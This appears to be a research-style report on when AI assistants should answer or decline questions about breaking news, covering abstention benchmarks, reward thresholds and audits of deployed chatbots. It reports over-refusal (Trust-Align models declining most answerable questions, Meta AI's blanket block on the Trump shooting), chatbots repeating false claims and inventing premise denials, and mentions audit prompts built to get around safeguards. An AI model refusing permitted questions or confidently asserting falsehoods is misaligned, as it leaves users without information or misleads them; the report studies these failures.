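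One experiment measured how copied reports affect language models that judge whether a claim is true. The claims were false statements about invented people, so the models had no other evidence. One report persuaded Llama 3.2, a small model, 6% of the time, and three identical reports from different outlets persuaded it 71% of the time. For the larger phi4, the figures were 21% and 90%. Identical copies had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. Copies could also outweigh a police statement, since *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repetition can reverse a model's usual preference for credible sources.

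Telling the model about the copying doesn't reliably fix the problem. When a note explained that the reports were reprints of one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all the false claims but also all the true ones, while the two small models mostly ignored the note. Shao and colleagues tested an instruction to count each source once, using artificial cases where they could calculate the right probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it perfectly. The instruction is correct for exact copies, but when reports from the same source had independent errors, following it took the models further from the right probability because they ignored real information in the extra reports. It also discards information from articles that include some reporting of their own.

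Removing copies before the model reads them worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied false claims it accepted fell from 57–67% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. A rule that only requires two separate sources is much weaker. The word-overlap method catches 92% of lightly edited reprints, so it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten reprints, and each copy it misses looks like a new source.

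It caught none of the articles that language models had reworded. For those, the researchers measured the share of an article's names, numbers and other details that did not appear in the earlier article, and treated a share below 40% as a sign of copying. This test caught 81–91% of the reworded copies and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. It recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had developed from the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. The test would often miss the link between two reporters who had spoken to the same official. To find that link, the assistant has to check whom each article cites, though two unnamed "law enforcement officials" may be the same person.

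### Whether the answer follows the evidence

The Twin Worlds method tests for a different weakness, answering from memory even when the model has been given documents. It replaces names with invented ones, translates the new answer back into the original names, and checks whether the new and first answers match. On GPT-5.1, they matched 80% of the time when the documents supported the answer and 22% of the time when the documents only mentioned the right people or places.

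Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions, chosen because repeated answers agreed and a sufficiency score favoured answering. One asked which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season, with a passage that said only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of these questions, against 9% for repeated sampling and 11% for the sufficiency check. Since the questions were selected for those two signals' failures, a fairer comparison is the best of the other methods, which abstained on 31%. Twin Worlds is also less prone to over-abstention. On a largely answerable set, GPT-5.1 abstained on 0.5% of questions with Twin Worlds and on 49.6% with the sufficiency check.

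After an attack, this method would be most useful for questions about people and offices, such as who the city's police chief is. It offers no protection against the ten reprints, because Twin Worlds tests only whether an answer follows from the documents. The reprints report a second gunman whatever the city is called, so the answer stays "yes" in every version and gets a perfect score.

Renaming the market may also miss a "no" that comes from what the model learned about attacks in general. It removes what the model learned about that place, but not the pattern that attackers nearly always act alone. A developer could test for this by deleting the sentences about suspects and asking again. If the assistant still answers "no" with the same confidence, the answer comes from the base rate.

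## How well retrieval-augmented models decline, and what training changes

Researchers need two rates to measure how well a model declines questions. The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions that it declines, and the attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that it tries to answer. An assistant that declined every question about the market attack would never name the wrong suspect, and it would get full marks on a test with only unanswerable questions. Its correct abstention rate would be 100%, but its attempt rate would be 0%. An assistant that always answers would have the reverse.

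Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, doesn't measure whether it declined the right ones. Suppose 30 of 100 questions are unanswerable and a model has 70% coverage. It may have declined exactly those 30, or it may have answered all of them and declined 30 answerable ones. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the attempted answers are right, so accuracy matters as well.

### Questions about things added too late to know

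*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured both rates with questions about the video game Minecraft, whose makers keep adding to it. The researchers saved the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and let models search only that copy. A language model wrote 700 answerable questions from the saved pages and 300 unanswerable ones from pages created later. A second model checked the questions, and the researchers reviewed the unanswerable ones by hand. One unanswerable question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the saved wiki covers only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

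When asked how many points copper horse armour gives in a game, Gemma 4 31B replied that the documents didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, invented an answer of 8. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's reply a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention, because the model had no way of knowing that the item didn't exist. The chatbots that denied the shooting of Charlie Kirk may have made the same mistake.

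The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them with extended thinking both on and off, which made 40 configurations. The table gives the averages.

| Search | Correct abstentions | Attempts on answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 90.6% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 97.3% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further rounds | 46.4% | 97.9% | 69.3% |

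A single search improved all three figures. Further rounds lowered correct abstentions by ten points and raised accuracy by less than one point. One question was about the types of "Sulfur Cube", a creature added after the cut-off. GPT-OSS 120B declined to answer after one search, but with more searches it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same and described the wrong one. An assistant that keeps searching for news of a second gunman could similarly return a report about another attack.

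Retrieving ten passages instead of five also lowered correct abstentions, from 56.8% to 51.7% across 11 models. Extra context in the question had the same effect. Each question opens with a short scene, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, which leads the search to familiar pages. When the researchers removed these scenes, the average rate of correct abstention for ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. A frightened user who describes where she is and what she has heard also gives a search engine more to match, whether or not anyone has published the answer.

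Individual models differed widely after one search:

| Model | Correct abstentions | Attempts on answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 73.7% | 96.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
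| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking off | 36.0% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |

Qwen3.5 27B was the most accurate model on answerable questions and one of the worst at declining. Larger open models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next families denied premises more often than they abstained, and the finding on release date changed when the researchers counted denials as abstentions. The findings on search held under either scoring rule.

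The best setting for a model can change as an event unfolds, as results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show. With thinking off, it declined 14 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than with thinking on, but also 17 points more of the answerable ones. If one unsupported reply is as bad as five needless abstentions, and wrong answers to answerable questions are ignored, turning thinking off is the better choice whenever more than about 20% of the questions are unanswerable. The share could easily be higher than that in the first hour after an attack and lower a week later.

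### Whether searching helps a model decline

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that search made models worse at declining. Half of their 1,188 questions are unanswerable. Some concern things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Nine models answered the questions without search and with up to ten searches per question. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstentions on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%. Joren and colleagues had also seen models abstain less when given documents.

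The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement with DeclineCraft. A model can tell from the wording alone that nobody has won the 2030 World Cup yet, so documents can only distract it. A question about copper horse armour looks like any other, and the model can tell that it lacks the answer only from the absence of the relevant page. "Is there a second gunman?" also looks ordinary, so a first search should help an assistant recognise that it can't answer.

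The two works agree on further searching. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 searches, accuracy peaked at about seven, while correct abstentions kept falling. A developer could therefore cap the number of searches, but the cap would have to apply only to repeated searches of the same material, because an assistant has good reason to look again when an event produces new reports every few minutes.

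Whether models abstained depended heavily on what the searches found. A language model sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for example by stating that something is uncertain. Six models abstained on only 16–20% of the questions when every document seemed to support an answer, but on 89–99% when every document indicated there was none. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13–22% of what the searches returned, because people mostly write about what they know.

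After an attack, a police statement that "we do not yet know whether anyone else was involved" would therefore be more likely to make an assistant decline than the 1:20 statement, which mentioned only one suspect. But the assistant's search also has to retrieve the statement. When the researchers added ten invented documents of this kind to the collection for each question, correct abstentions rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search seldom ranked them highly.

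Changing the prompt worked better. Telling six models that they could abstain raised correct abstentions from 50.2% to 60.2%, and giving them examples raised the figure to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points in both cases.

Earlier questions in a conversation can undo some of this. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to decline the last question as the number of answerable questions before it grew. A user creates this pattern by asking which market it was, which hospital took the wounded and which roads are closed before asking about a second gunman.

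### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

It matters whether a model declines for the right reason, because an assistant that lacks a document should search again, while one that has two conflicting reports may do better to hedge. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two sets of 100 questions that leading models could answer, one with a single passage per question and one with several documents. Language models then damaged the questions or texts in 176 ways, such as removing a necessary fact or making a passage give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. The tested model should still answer after mild damage, but decline and name the defect after worse damage.

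The evaluation used 1,600 single-passage tests and 1,506 multi-document tests. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best at declining in the single-passage tests, where it named the right defect 73.0% of the time, but it did so only 36.1% of the time in the multi-document tests. DeepSeek-R1 was the best model in the multi-document tests, at 47.4%. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet think for longer added less than one percentage point.

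GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the single-passage cases that called for a refusal, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable ones and often named the wrong defect. Across models, those that missed fewer refusals tended to make more needless ones (correlation −0.78). Models handled missing information best and often gave it as the reason when the defect was something else. An assistant that mistakes conflicting information for missing information may keep searching, which makes it more likely to answer anyway.

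Muhamed and colleagues treat refusal as the right response to a serious contradiction. That makes sense when sources give different revenue figures for a company, since only one can be true, but when successive official death tolls differ, an assistant can report each one with its date instead of refusing.

For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about fictional companies and people so that models couldn't answer from memory. The set has 54 answerable questions, the same 54 with the relevant documents removed, three with contradictory documents and three with documents cut off partway. They ran all 114 in Japanese and in English translation.

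| Model | Correct abstentions, Japanese | Correct abstentions, English | Answerable questions declined, Japanese | Answerable questions declined, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% | 93.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3% | 86.7% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at declining but also over-abstained the most, and its over-abstention more than doubled when the questions were translated into English. Itai and colleagues report that it also noticed all three contradictions, whereas many models relied on one source and ignored the other. Three cases are too few to prove much, because by the binomial calculation used earlier for error limits, a model with three successes in three attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to 63%.

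### The threshold inside a reward

Developers can also train models to abstain. In reinforcement learning, a model replies to each question several times, a program scores the replies, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scoring determines when abstaining is a better choice than answering.

Scoring rules for mathematics often give models no incentive to abstain. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, gave 1 point for a right answer and 0.2 for putting the final answer in the right format. A correctly formatted guess earns at least 0.2, which is the most an abstention can earn, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is. This amounts to an abstention threshold of zero.

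Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model gets a question right in 12 of 16 attempts, answering earns an average of (12 − 4)/16, or 0.5. That is more than 0, so training favours answering. If it is right in only 6 of 16 attempts, answering earns (6 − 10)/16, or −0.25, so training favours abstaining. Answering and abstaining earn the same at 8 right answers in 16, so the threshold for answering is 0.50.

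As with the exam scores described earlier, a larger penalty for a wrong answer sets a higher threshold, and so does partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.5 and a wrong answer still loses 1, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

The developer sets these numbers before training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* objects that such rewards fix a single risk tolerance that users can't change later. A model trained with a threshold of 0.50 would aim to answer "no" about the second gunman at a confidence of 0.80, even when the woman near the market needs a threshold of 0.89. The model also learns from questions with settled answers. It may learn to decline the kinds of question it often got wrong in training, which could differ from the kinds it gets wrong in the first hours of an attack.

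A developer can instead reward accurate statements of confidence, for example by subtracting the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time, stating 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25, and stating 0.5 gives the same. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when the stated confidence matches the model's actual accuracy of 0.7.

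A separate program then has to compare the stated confidence with a threshold. Li and colleagues see this as a drawback because the extra step takes time and often produces a warning that the user can't act on. But the separation is an advantage for breaking news, because the program can apply different thresholds at two o'clock and at midnight without changing the model, provided that the model's confidence stays calibrated on news.

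### What models lose when they learn to decline

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same question, one marked as better, and makes a model more likely to produce the better one. Trust-Align used this method to train models to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain otherwise. Abstain-R1 used reinforcement learning to train a model to reply "I don't know" and state what information is missing. Thakur and colleagues compared these models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from, on DeclineCraft after one search.

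| Model | Correct abstentions | Attempts on answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

Both Trust-Align models lost more than half of their accuracy on answerable questions, mainly because they declined to answer. The 3B version declined 395 of the 700 answerable questions. Other configurations averaged 65.7% accuracy on those 395, so other models could answer most of them. The search had found the source passage for 91% of the 700, so the 3B model had the passage containing the answer for at least 332 of the questions it declined.

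Training made the model better at recognising when an answer was missing. If Qwen2.5 3B had declined extra questions at random until it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, its correct abstention rate would have risen to about 71%, well short of the 89.3% that Trust-Align 3B reached. But the answers Trust-Align 3B attempted were hardly more accurate than before training (52.2% against 50.3%), so it had not become much better at recognising when its own answer was wrong.

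Part of Abstain-R1's gain came from its prompt. When the researchers gave the untrained 3B model the same prompt, it declined 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, declined the same share of unanswerable questions as Abstain-R1 (87.7%) and attempted more of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the three models along the existing trade-off instead of beyond it.

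That trade-off combines the best results of different models, some with far more than 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what any one model could achieve by changing its own threshold. The comparison also puts Trust-Align at a disadvantage, because DeclineCraft allows answers from memory and Trust-Align's training discouraged them. This disadvantage would matter less for news, since a model's memory contains little about an attack that happened two hours ago, but declining when the answer is in the documents would matter just as much.

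A strict prompt has a similar effect. RefusalBench's prompt restricts models to the supplied text. When Thakur and colleagues tried it with a single passage per question, nine configurations declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions and 33–78% of the answerable ones. Some refusals of answerable questions were correct under that prompt, because the supplied passage was the right one for only 46% of those questions.

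Preference training can still work better than training a model to imitate good replies. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of the open model OLMo 2 and found that preference training improved refusal accuracy at every size, by a factor of 3.4 at 7 billion parameters. The best preference-trained version reached only 19.3%.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets in 2025 and found that training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. Later results from DeclineCraft suggest that retrieved documents change this effect. Without search, turning thinking on lowered correct abstentions by an average of 14 points across 13 models. After one search, it lowered them by only 0.9 points on average. Six Qwen3 models gained an average of 11.6 points, and the other seven models lost the same amount.

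Li and colleagues found evidence that one kind of training can improve both reasoning and abstention. They trained models on 70,352 pairs of worked solutions, each labelled with a stronger model's judgement of which solution was more reliable, and then gave them the usual mathematics training. Compared with the usual training alone, this raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 2.2 points and its score on Kirichenko and colleagues' test by 5.6 points. The test score combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were correct. Training can therefore change the trade-off between reasoning and abstention. But a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of comparisons still declined only 51.6% of the unanswerable questions when it wasn't told to abstain.

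### Changing the threshold without retraining

A developer who wants to change the threshold every hour can't retrain the model that often, so the obvious place to state it is the prompt. The stated threshold had little effect on Moon's small models, but the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as it rose.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes a more detailed test. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and told it to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. They estimated its real confidence beforehand, from the probabilities it gave to the options. Abstentions rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o was too cautious and its response was too gradual. The curve that the researchers fitted implies these rates for an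 answer with a real confidence of 80%:

| Stated threshold | What an obedient model would do | How often GPT-4o would abstain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | always answer | 30% |
| 46% | always answer | 50% |
| 90% | always abstain | 80% |

A developer who wants GPT-4o to be equally likely to answer and abstain at 80% confidence would have to state a threshold of about 46%. Other models would need different corrections, because a one-point rise in confidence offset a 1.80-point rise in the stated threshold for GPT-4o, 1.05 points for DeepSeek and 0.66 points for Gemma 3.

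With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, then used one that made Gemma 3 abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. A developer would have to repeat this work for each new model, and a correction fitted to multiple-choice questions without documents might not hold for news.

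Stating the penalty for an error in the prompt didn't work well either. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models mostly kept answering even when the penalty was high, although their stated confidence was often useful. A program that applied the best threshold to that confidence would have avoided large losses.

Some newer models are also poor at choosing which answers to withhold. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), researchers recorded a model's answers to factual questions, then asked it the same questions with an option to abstain. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 16.9% of the questions it had got wrong and 14.1% of those it had got right. GPT-4o separated the two groups better, abstaining on 84.6% and 65.1% respectively, but this meant it withheld most of its right answers.

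Training models to follow stated thresholds has had mixed results. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the failed method mentioned earlier. For each training question, the researchers picked a random threshold between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. The trained model hallucinated less overall, but in preliminary experiments it abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* presents a later method, RLEC, which trains models to adapt their decisions to the stated target.

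A separate program can enforce a new threshold immediately. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the system withholds an answer if the model's stated confidence is missing or too low, or if the program can't parse the output. It records the model's own decision to abstain but doesn't act on it. A news assistant should probably act on that decision too, because the model may have detected a conflict that its confidence score doesn't reflect.

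*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies the threshold to a score based on evidence. It splits a scientific claim into conditions and calculates a margin for each by subtracting the strength of the contradicting evidence from that of the supporting evidence. The score is the size of the largest margin, positive or negative, among the critical conditions. Developers can trade coverage against risk by moving the threshold, without retraining. But if "a second gunman fled the market" were split into a condition about the market and one about the gunman, strong evidence for the first could produce a high score while the second remained unresolved.

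### Evidence frozen at one moment

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers fixed the documents before asking the first question. Xie and colleagues did test live web search, and six models declined 46.5% of the unanswerable questions with it, compared with 50.2% with a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. But they didn't track any question from before its answer was known until after it was widely known. During an attack, declining a question may be right at first but become over-abstention within an hour, once the answer is known.

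A developer could adapt DeclineCraft to measure that change. The wiki's page on copper horse armour appeared on 29 July 2025, so a model should decline a question about the armour when given a copy of the wiki from the day before, and answer it when given a copy from the day after. Hourly copies of news pages would allow the same test for a shooting or an election, though early reports are wrong more often than a game's wiki.

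The published results also leave out the strongest current models. DeclineCraft includes no Claude models, and from its newest Google and OpenAI flagship families it includes only smaller versions, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. None of the four retrieval benchmarks includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. These models may decline better than their predecessors, but release date did not predict how well models declined on DeclineCraft.

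## What deployed assistants do with live news

Some companies have handled breaking news by stopping their assistants from discussing it. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, Meta programmed Meta AI to reply that it couldn't provide any information about the attack. Joel Kaplan, the company's vice-president for global policy, explained in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the model had finished its training before the attack and that early accounts were confused, including claims that the attempt hadn't happened. Meta later changed the replies, and Kaplan admitted that "we should have done this sooner."

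A block doesn't depend on the assistant's confidence, so it stays in place after the facts become clear. Officials soon confirmed that someone had shot at Trump and that he had survived, but Meta AI could say so only after somebody at Meta changed the rule. Kaplan wrote that, in a small number of cases, Meta AI still gave wrong answers despite the block and sometimes asserted that the attack had never happened, which is what the block was meant to prevent. A developer who uses a block could at least make it expire after a few hours unless somebody renews it.

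In May 2024, some of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, repeated a satirical article about eating rocks and forum advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue. Google then wrote that it aimed not to show overviews for hard news, "where freshness and factuality are important." Leaving out an overview does less harm than declining to answer in a chat, because the user still sees the ordinary links. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* describes a test with 100 questions about the British general election, carried out in the two weeks before the vote of 4 July 2024. Google's chatbot, Gemini, often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered.

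### How often Google summarises the news

Later measurements of Google's rule seem to contradict one another. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an Australian study by Shir Weinbrand, who analysed more than 17,000 search results from April to June 2025. Nearly half of the political and news searches produced an AI Overview. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) reports that Newzdash, a company that tracks news in search results, found overviews for only 5.38% of breaking news and major headlines in March 2026.

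The choice of searches probably explains much of the gap. Weinbrand included searches about political issues, elections and politicians, and many of these searches concern topics with years of settled background. Newzdash's figures vary by topic, from 60.51% for health to 16.86% for world news and 14.40% for national news. The studies also differ in country and date.

Google may also be relaxing its rule. Tobitt (2026), in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, reports that in June 2026 the company began placing Top Stories, a row of links to news articles, inside some AI Overviews. Among trending-news searches in the United States and Britain that produced a Top Stories row, about 15–17% had it inside an overview. The share with any overview must be at least that high, because some overviews appear above a separate Top Stories row. These figures cover "trending"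 searches in July, while the March data covered "breaking news and major headlines", so they don't prove that Google now summarises three times as much breaking news.

Whether Google shows an overview may also depend on how a search is worded. In July 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked Google 30 full questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and 27 of the questions produced an overview. Many of the stories were months old by then, and Google called such questions rare. Still, the woman near the market would also type a full question about one disputed detail, so she might get an overview when someone who searched for "market shooting" would not.

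When Google declines to show an AI Overview, it doesn't explain why. Some of Weinbrand's searches, mostly about political figures and sensitive topics, returned only the notice "An AI Overview is not available for this search." The ADM+S Centre points out that users can't tell whether reliable information is missing, something has broken or Google has chosen not to answer. After an attack, knowing the reason would help them decide whether to wait, try again or look elsewhere.

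### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about uncertainty

When NPR asked about propaganda, OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI quoted a passage instructing the assistant to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise positions with the strongest scientific support. This guidance suits a question about vaccines better than one about a shooting two hours ago, for which there is no science to consult and reliable sources may know very little. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, one of them honesty and transparency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026).

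Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to "note when claims are disputed" and when sources may conflict or have a particular viewpoint. In this report's terms, that is a preference for hedged answers. In their statements to NPR, neither company gave a confidence level below which the assistant should decline to answer, or called for more caution in the first hours of an event.

OpenAI and Anthropic both point to web search as the way their assistants handle recent events. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask" and Anthropic's description of a tool that gives Claude content from after its training. AI companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search. Suzgun and colleagues found that of the five frontier assistants they tested, only Claude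 and Grok had default instructions that the public could read and quote. Outsiders therefore have to infer most of what they know about thresholds from how assistants behave.

### Fewer refusals and more false answers

The longest record of how deployed assistants handle live news comes from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims spreading online. Each chatbot is tested on ten claims, each in three versions (Desmarais, *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, 2025). One version is neutral, one assumes that the claim is true, and one tries to get around the model's safeguards (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). Each chatbot therefore gets 30 prompts, and ten chatbots give 300 responses.

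In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share with no answer fell from 31% to zero. The table also includes two months in between, with figures from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The last column shows the selective risk, calculated from the other figures.

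| Month | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Refuted the claim | False share of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

False answers nearly doubled over the year, but selective risk rose only from 26% to 35% because the chatbots answered many more questions. Of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals, in effect 17 became false answers and 14 became refutations.

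Whether that was a bad exchange depends on how harmful a refusal is. NewsGuard's (2025) broader "fail rate", which treats a refusal as being as bad as a false answer, improved from 49% to 35%. But with the penalties used earlier, 10 for an error and 2 for silence, the average loss per 100 prompts rose from 242 to 350. The two years come out equal if a refusal is 55% as bad as a false answer (17/31). Few people would consider a refusal that harmful compared with a false all-clear during an attack.

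Axios reports that AI companies made their chatbots less likely to decline questions and gave them access to the web. Both changes came in the same period, so the audits can't show which one caused the damage. NewsGuard blames the combination, because chatbots that once declined by citing their training cutoff now draw on websites that propagandists have seeded with falsehoods.

Results for individual chatbots do not all fit this account. Perplexity refuted every false claim in August 2024, according to The Decoder, and repeated almost half of them a year later. It had always searched the web and had answered every prompt in the first audit, so neither gaining web search nor refusing less often explains why it got worse. Claude repeated 10% in both years, which shows that a chatbot can answer every prompt and still repeat few false claims. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, but with 30 prompts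 that is an increase from two answers to five.

The claims also change every month, and there are only ten of them. Between July and August 2025 the false-answer rate rose by 15 percentage points, although refusals fell by only five. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025 instead, the increase would have been two points. To separate the causes, a tester would have to test each chatbot on the same claims with search on and off, and with and without permission to decline.

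NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That rate is lower than in August 2025 and about the same as in June 2025, so the audits show no steady trend after refusals disappeared. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells source ratings and data that AI companies can use as safeguards.

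A separate test also found that chatbots tended not to decline questions. In March 2025 the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from articles and asked them to identify each source article. DW reports that ChatGPT got 134 of 200 wrong, signalled doubt 15 times and never declined to answer.

### A false report that looked well sourced

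One case from the June 2025 audit shows that an assistant can be wrong about live news even when its answer seems well supported. During the war between Israel and Iran, people online claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane flying secretly into Iran. The established news outlets The Telegraph and News.com.au carried the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, Talbot and Olson asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X told users that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing.

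NewsGuard refuted the claim by checking the flights' histories and writing to the tracking company. The airline had also denied it on its website. An assistant can search for a statement like this from the company named in a story. Waiting alone did not help, because after six days the better-known publishers still carried the false version, and most confidence signals would have favoured it.

Attribution is a partial remedy if readers know who is behind a source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes an audit of 168 answers about American elections that NewsGuard published in September 2026. In 48.2% of the answers, seven chatbots cited partisan sites that look like local newspapers, but only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A hedged answer that begins "a local news site reports" would mislead a reader who takes the site for an ordinary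 paper.

### Same-day questions with known answers

NewsGuard's audits measure how chatbots handle falsehoods, which are a small part of the news. For ordinary facts, the best evidence is a February 2026 audit by Suzgun and colleagues, mainly at Stanford, which tested six chatbots on same-day questions from BBC stories. Four scored above 90%. The researchers also tested four chatbots on 100 questions containing a subtle false premise. One question asked for a figure "according to the Heritage Foundation" that the BBC had attributed to a different organisation.

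| Chatbot | Ordinary questions right | False-premise questions right | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

The ordinary scores are an upper limit on the accuracy users get, because each question came with five possible answers. On one day in April 2026, the researchers asked 850 paired questions with and without the options. Without the options, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%, but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same. The ordinary questions also had no option to abstain, so the scores measure accuracy at full coverage and include lucky guesses.

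The false-premise questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", which the researchers counted as correct, so the third column is close to a correct abstention rate. GPT-5's 19% is barely above the 17% expected from random guessing. Claude detected 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so it sometimes detected a false premise and still picked an answer that relied on it. A separate program could catch some of these cases by withholding the answer whenever the model's reasoning identifies the premise as false.

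These results come from four days of English questions that another model had written to mislead. They show how chatbots can fail but don't measure how often ordinary users encounter the failure. The same mistake could easily occur after an attack, though. If there was only one gunman and someone asks "Which street did the second gunman escape down?", a chatbot that accepts the premise may name a street.

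High accuracy doesn't imply good sourcing. In a test by the BBC and other European broadcasters, 76% of Gemini's responses had significant problems, against 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity (Tech Brew, 2025). Most of Gemini's problems concerned sources, and 72% of its responses attributed something wrongly or gave no source. A few months later, newer Gemini models were among the most accurate in the Stanford audit, which scored only whether the answer was right.

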